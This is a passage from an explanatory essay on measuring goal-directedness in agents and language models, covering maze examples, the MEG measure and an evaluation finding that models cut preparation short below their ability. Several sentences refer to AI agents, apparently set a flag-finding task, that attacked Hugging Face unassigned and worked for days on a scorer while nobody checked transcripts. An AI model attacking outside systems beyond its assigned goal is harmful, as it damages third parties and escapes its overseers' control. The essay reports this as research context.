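Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes the best available step towards it. Starting from even odds, an observer who has watched something for a while should conclude:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / (*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device))

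They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. As an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons. Their results convert into these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
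| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Almost 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct journey to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule was unlikely to lead there by accident.

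The answer depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed goal, the agent description did worse than the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change on the way, the agent description of the same path did better by about 700 trillion to one. They also had the triangle follow the walls, and the device description did much better. But "keep away from walls" was not one of the four goals considered, so this result rules out only that the triangle was heading for a balloon.

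### Ten moves in a maze

As a smaller example, suppose a machine is in a ten-by-ten maze and can try to move up, down, left or right at each step. It makes ten moves, each the single best step towards the exit.

If the machine moves at random, the probability of this path is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose that it is heading for some cell and takes the best step 90 per cent of the time. The probability of ten best steps is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. An observer who doesn't know which cell it is heading for, and treats all 100 as equally likely, has to divide this by 100, which gives 0.0035. That is about 3,700 times the probability under random movement, and including the other cells the machine might have been heading for can only raise the total.

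Random movement is a weak alternative to compare against, though. A machine that runs through a fixed list of ten moves could produce the same path. An observer who favours none of the roughly one million such lists can predict the first run no better than chance, but after that run she knows the list. If this machine also makes a wrong move one time in ten, the goal description and the list description give every later run the same probability, so watching more runs will not tell her which is right.

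She has to move the exit to tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose a light marks the exit, so that a machine could detect the change, and the best route from the start now differs from the list in six of its ten moves. The machine takes the new route. At each of those six moves, the observed step had a probability of 0.9 under the goal description and one-third of 0.1 under the list description, which is 27 times smaller. Over six moves, the odds in favour of the goal description are 27⁶, or about 390 million, to one. If the machine had repeated its old moves and walked into a wall, the odds would have heavily favoured the list description.

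The programmer who wrote the list of moves knew where the exit was. If she types in a new list the next morning, "it is trying to reach the exit" describes her and the machine together well over two days, but it describes the machine alone badly over two minutes. Asking who chose the moves can therefore improve a prediction as well as settle who is responsible.

A third machine might look up each move in a table, with an entry for every position of the machine and the exit. It would pass the test with the moved exit without ever working out a route. The table needs 9,900 entries, or about 20,000 bits. To predict the machine's moves, a person who knows that it goes to the exit needs only a short method for finding the quickest route and a map of the maze, which takes 180 bits, one for each place an inner wall could be. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about the Go program AlphaGo.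 One of its networks plays well without looking ahead, and "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

On Dennett's account, the table has the goal of reaching the exit in the only sense that matters for prediction. But if somebody knocks down a wall, a machine that works out its route will take the short cut, while one that follows the table will still go the long way round. Each change after which the goal description still predicts correctly is evidence that it covers more than the cases people have already seen. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face learned that nobody checked the transcripts, that would be a change comparable to moving the exit.

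### Prediction gained over chance

The comparison with a device needs a list of possible devices, and nobody has a sensible one for a language model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal description with pure chance instead. They first say how something with a given goal would behave if it were more or less good at pursuing it:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*βQ*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*b*))

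Here *Q*(*a*) is how much action *a* helps with the goal, and the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. *β* sets how strongly the probabilities favor better actions. At 0 all actions are equally likely, and the higher *β* is, the more likely the best action becomes. A formula of the same form turns a language model's scores into probabilities for the next word.

The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over chance when *β* is set to fit the behaviour as well as possible:

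MEG = average of Σ (ln *P*(*a*) − ln(1/*n*))

In this formula *n* is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the decisions. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that goes to it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that ignores it scores 0.

MEG gives the ten moves in the maze a score of 10 × ln 4, or 13.9. The earlier comparison gave 3,700, whose natural logarithm is 8.2. That is 5.7 lower because the observer didn't know which of 100 cells was the goal (4.6) and expected a slip one time in ten (1.1). MEG makes no deduction for either. It uses whichever goal fits best, so an observer can't tell from the score whether she chose the goal afterwards to suit the path.

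MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side and a wind blowing towards it. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they enlarged the goal to three squares, the best policy's score fell to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. With four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9. They also used a neural network to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, and those scores stayed between 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal square.

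In the other test they mixed in random moves. With 10 per cent of the moves random, the score for the true goal was only 2.4, and with half random it was 0.2. The drop from 37.8 looks too steep for a machine that still does the right thing nine times out of ten. The cause is probably the formula's assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, since a random move is as likely to go over the cliff as in any other direction. Something can therefore pursue a goal and still score low if its mistakes don't fit that assumption.

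MacDermott and colleagues point out other odd properties of the measure. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. Any machine with fixed behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. The score also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. The machine with the list of moves scores 13.9 only as long as the exit stays in the same place. They suggest deliberately changing the conditions and measuring again, following earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

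*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness, and concludes that nobody can measure it objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. The observer does have to choose which goals to consider, what to compare them with, and what sort of mistakes to expect, and the triangle with the changing goal shows that behaviour doesn't determine these choices. But once she has made them and written down a prediction for the moved exit, the machine's behaviour can show that the prediction is false, which is as much objectivity as Dennett claimed.

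### Language models that stop measuring

A weak chess player loses most games and may be trying as hard as she can. A measure based on success alone would credit her with little interest in winning. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

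A model scores 1 if it uses all the ability it has, even if it has little, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

They estimated ability by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. Sixteen readings of an 8-centimetre block cut the typical error of the average from 8 millimetres to 2. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors there to calculate how tall a tower it ought to manage. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 centimetres high on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17.4 and its towers in fact average 16.9, it scores 1.9/2.4, or 0.79. (These heights are invented.)

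They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task. Most scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be chance. All the models took fewer readings when finding a block's height was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, output that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. A prompt to "really go for it" improved the results of the one model they report it for, but those results were still below the level of its ability.

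The description "the model is trying to build the tallest tower" correctly predicts that the model will measure blocks and stack the tall ones, but wrongly predicts that it will measure until it is sure. An engineer would predict the model's behavior better with a description that keeps the goal and adds that the model cuts the preparation short. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so she could use what she learned about a model on one task to predict how it would do on another.

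A low score has at least two other possible explanations. Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, but companies may also have trained the models to keep their output short, and a model that pursued that goal perfectly would score badly on towers. Or a model might not have worked out how the parts of the task fit together, though the transcripts suggest that this was rare. The tests also date from the spring of 2025 and used only toy blocks. Hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for days on a scorer, which doesn't look like cutting preparation short.

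A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tested an agent under changed conditions, as the maze example calls for. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, which favours a description in terms of the assigned goal. It also coped with tasks that required it to reach one goal before another. But how well it did depended on the difficulty of the task, and it was affected by things that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task. A description in terms of the assigned goal would fail to predict the effect of these decoys, since an agent that wanted only that goal would have ignored them.

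### What a thermostat scores

A thermostat scores very high on these measures. Suppose it checks the room once a minute, and one of its two settings is always better for keeping the room at 20 degrees. If it always picks the better setting, its MEG is ln 2 per check, or about 1,000 for a day, compared with 13.9 for the machine in the maze. MEG rises with the number of decisions, so a simple machine that runs for long enough will score higher than a more sophisticated one. On the measure that Everitt and colleagues use, a working thermostat would presumably score 1, higher than most of the language models they tested.

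Dennett accepts that a thermostat is an intentional system, though a very poor example of one. Orseau and colleagues put it "on the knife edge", because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "if it is below 20, switch on the heating" are about equally long. The second also predicts that the thermostat will keep signalling to the boiler after it breaks, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would light a fire or put on a coat. Dennett adds that the same device, wired up differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the means to buy fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and "it wants the room warm" would predict more and more behaviour that no short rule covers. For a language model, one would want to know in how many different situations the same goal keeps predicting what it does, which a single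 score doesn't record.

A high score also does not show that a machine feels anything. The calculation uses only actions and their results, so a hungry mouse and a clockwork mouse that makes the same moves get the same score.

Responsibility doesn't depend on the number either. If a thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees all winter and the tenant gets an enormous bill, the person to ask is whoever set it to 20. A faulty thermostat that lets the pipes freeze would score badly, but its manufacturer might still have to pay. A court dealing with an AI agent might want to know how strongly it tended towards a harmful result, as evidence of what its developers could have foreseen.

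The score also doesn't show where a goal came from. The owner chose the 20 degrees, and OpenAI's staff chose the flag that their agents had to find, but nobody there chose the attack on Hugging Face. The formulas would apply to all three goals in the same way. Finding out which goals a person assigned requires reading the instructions and the training records.
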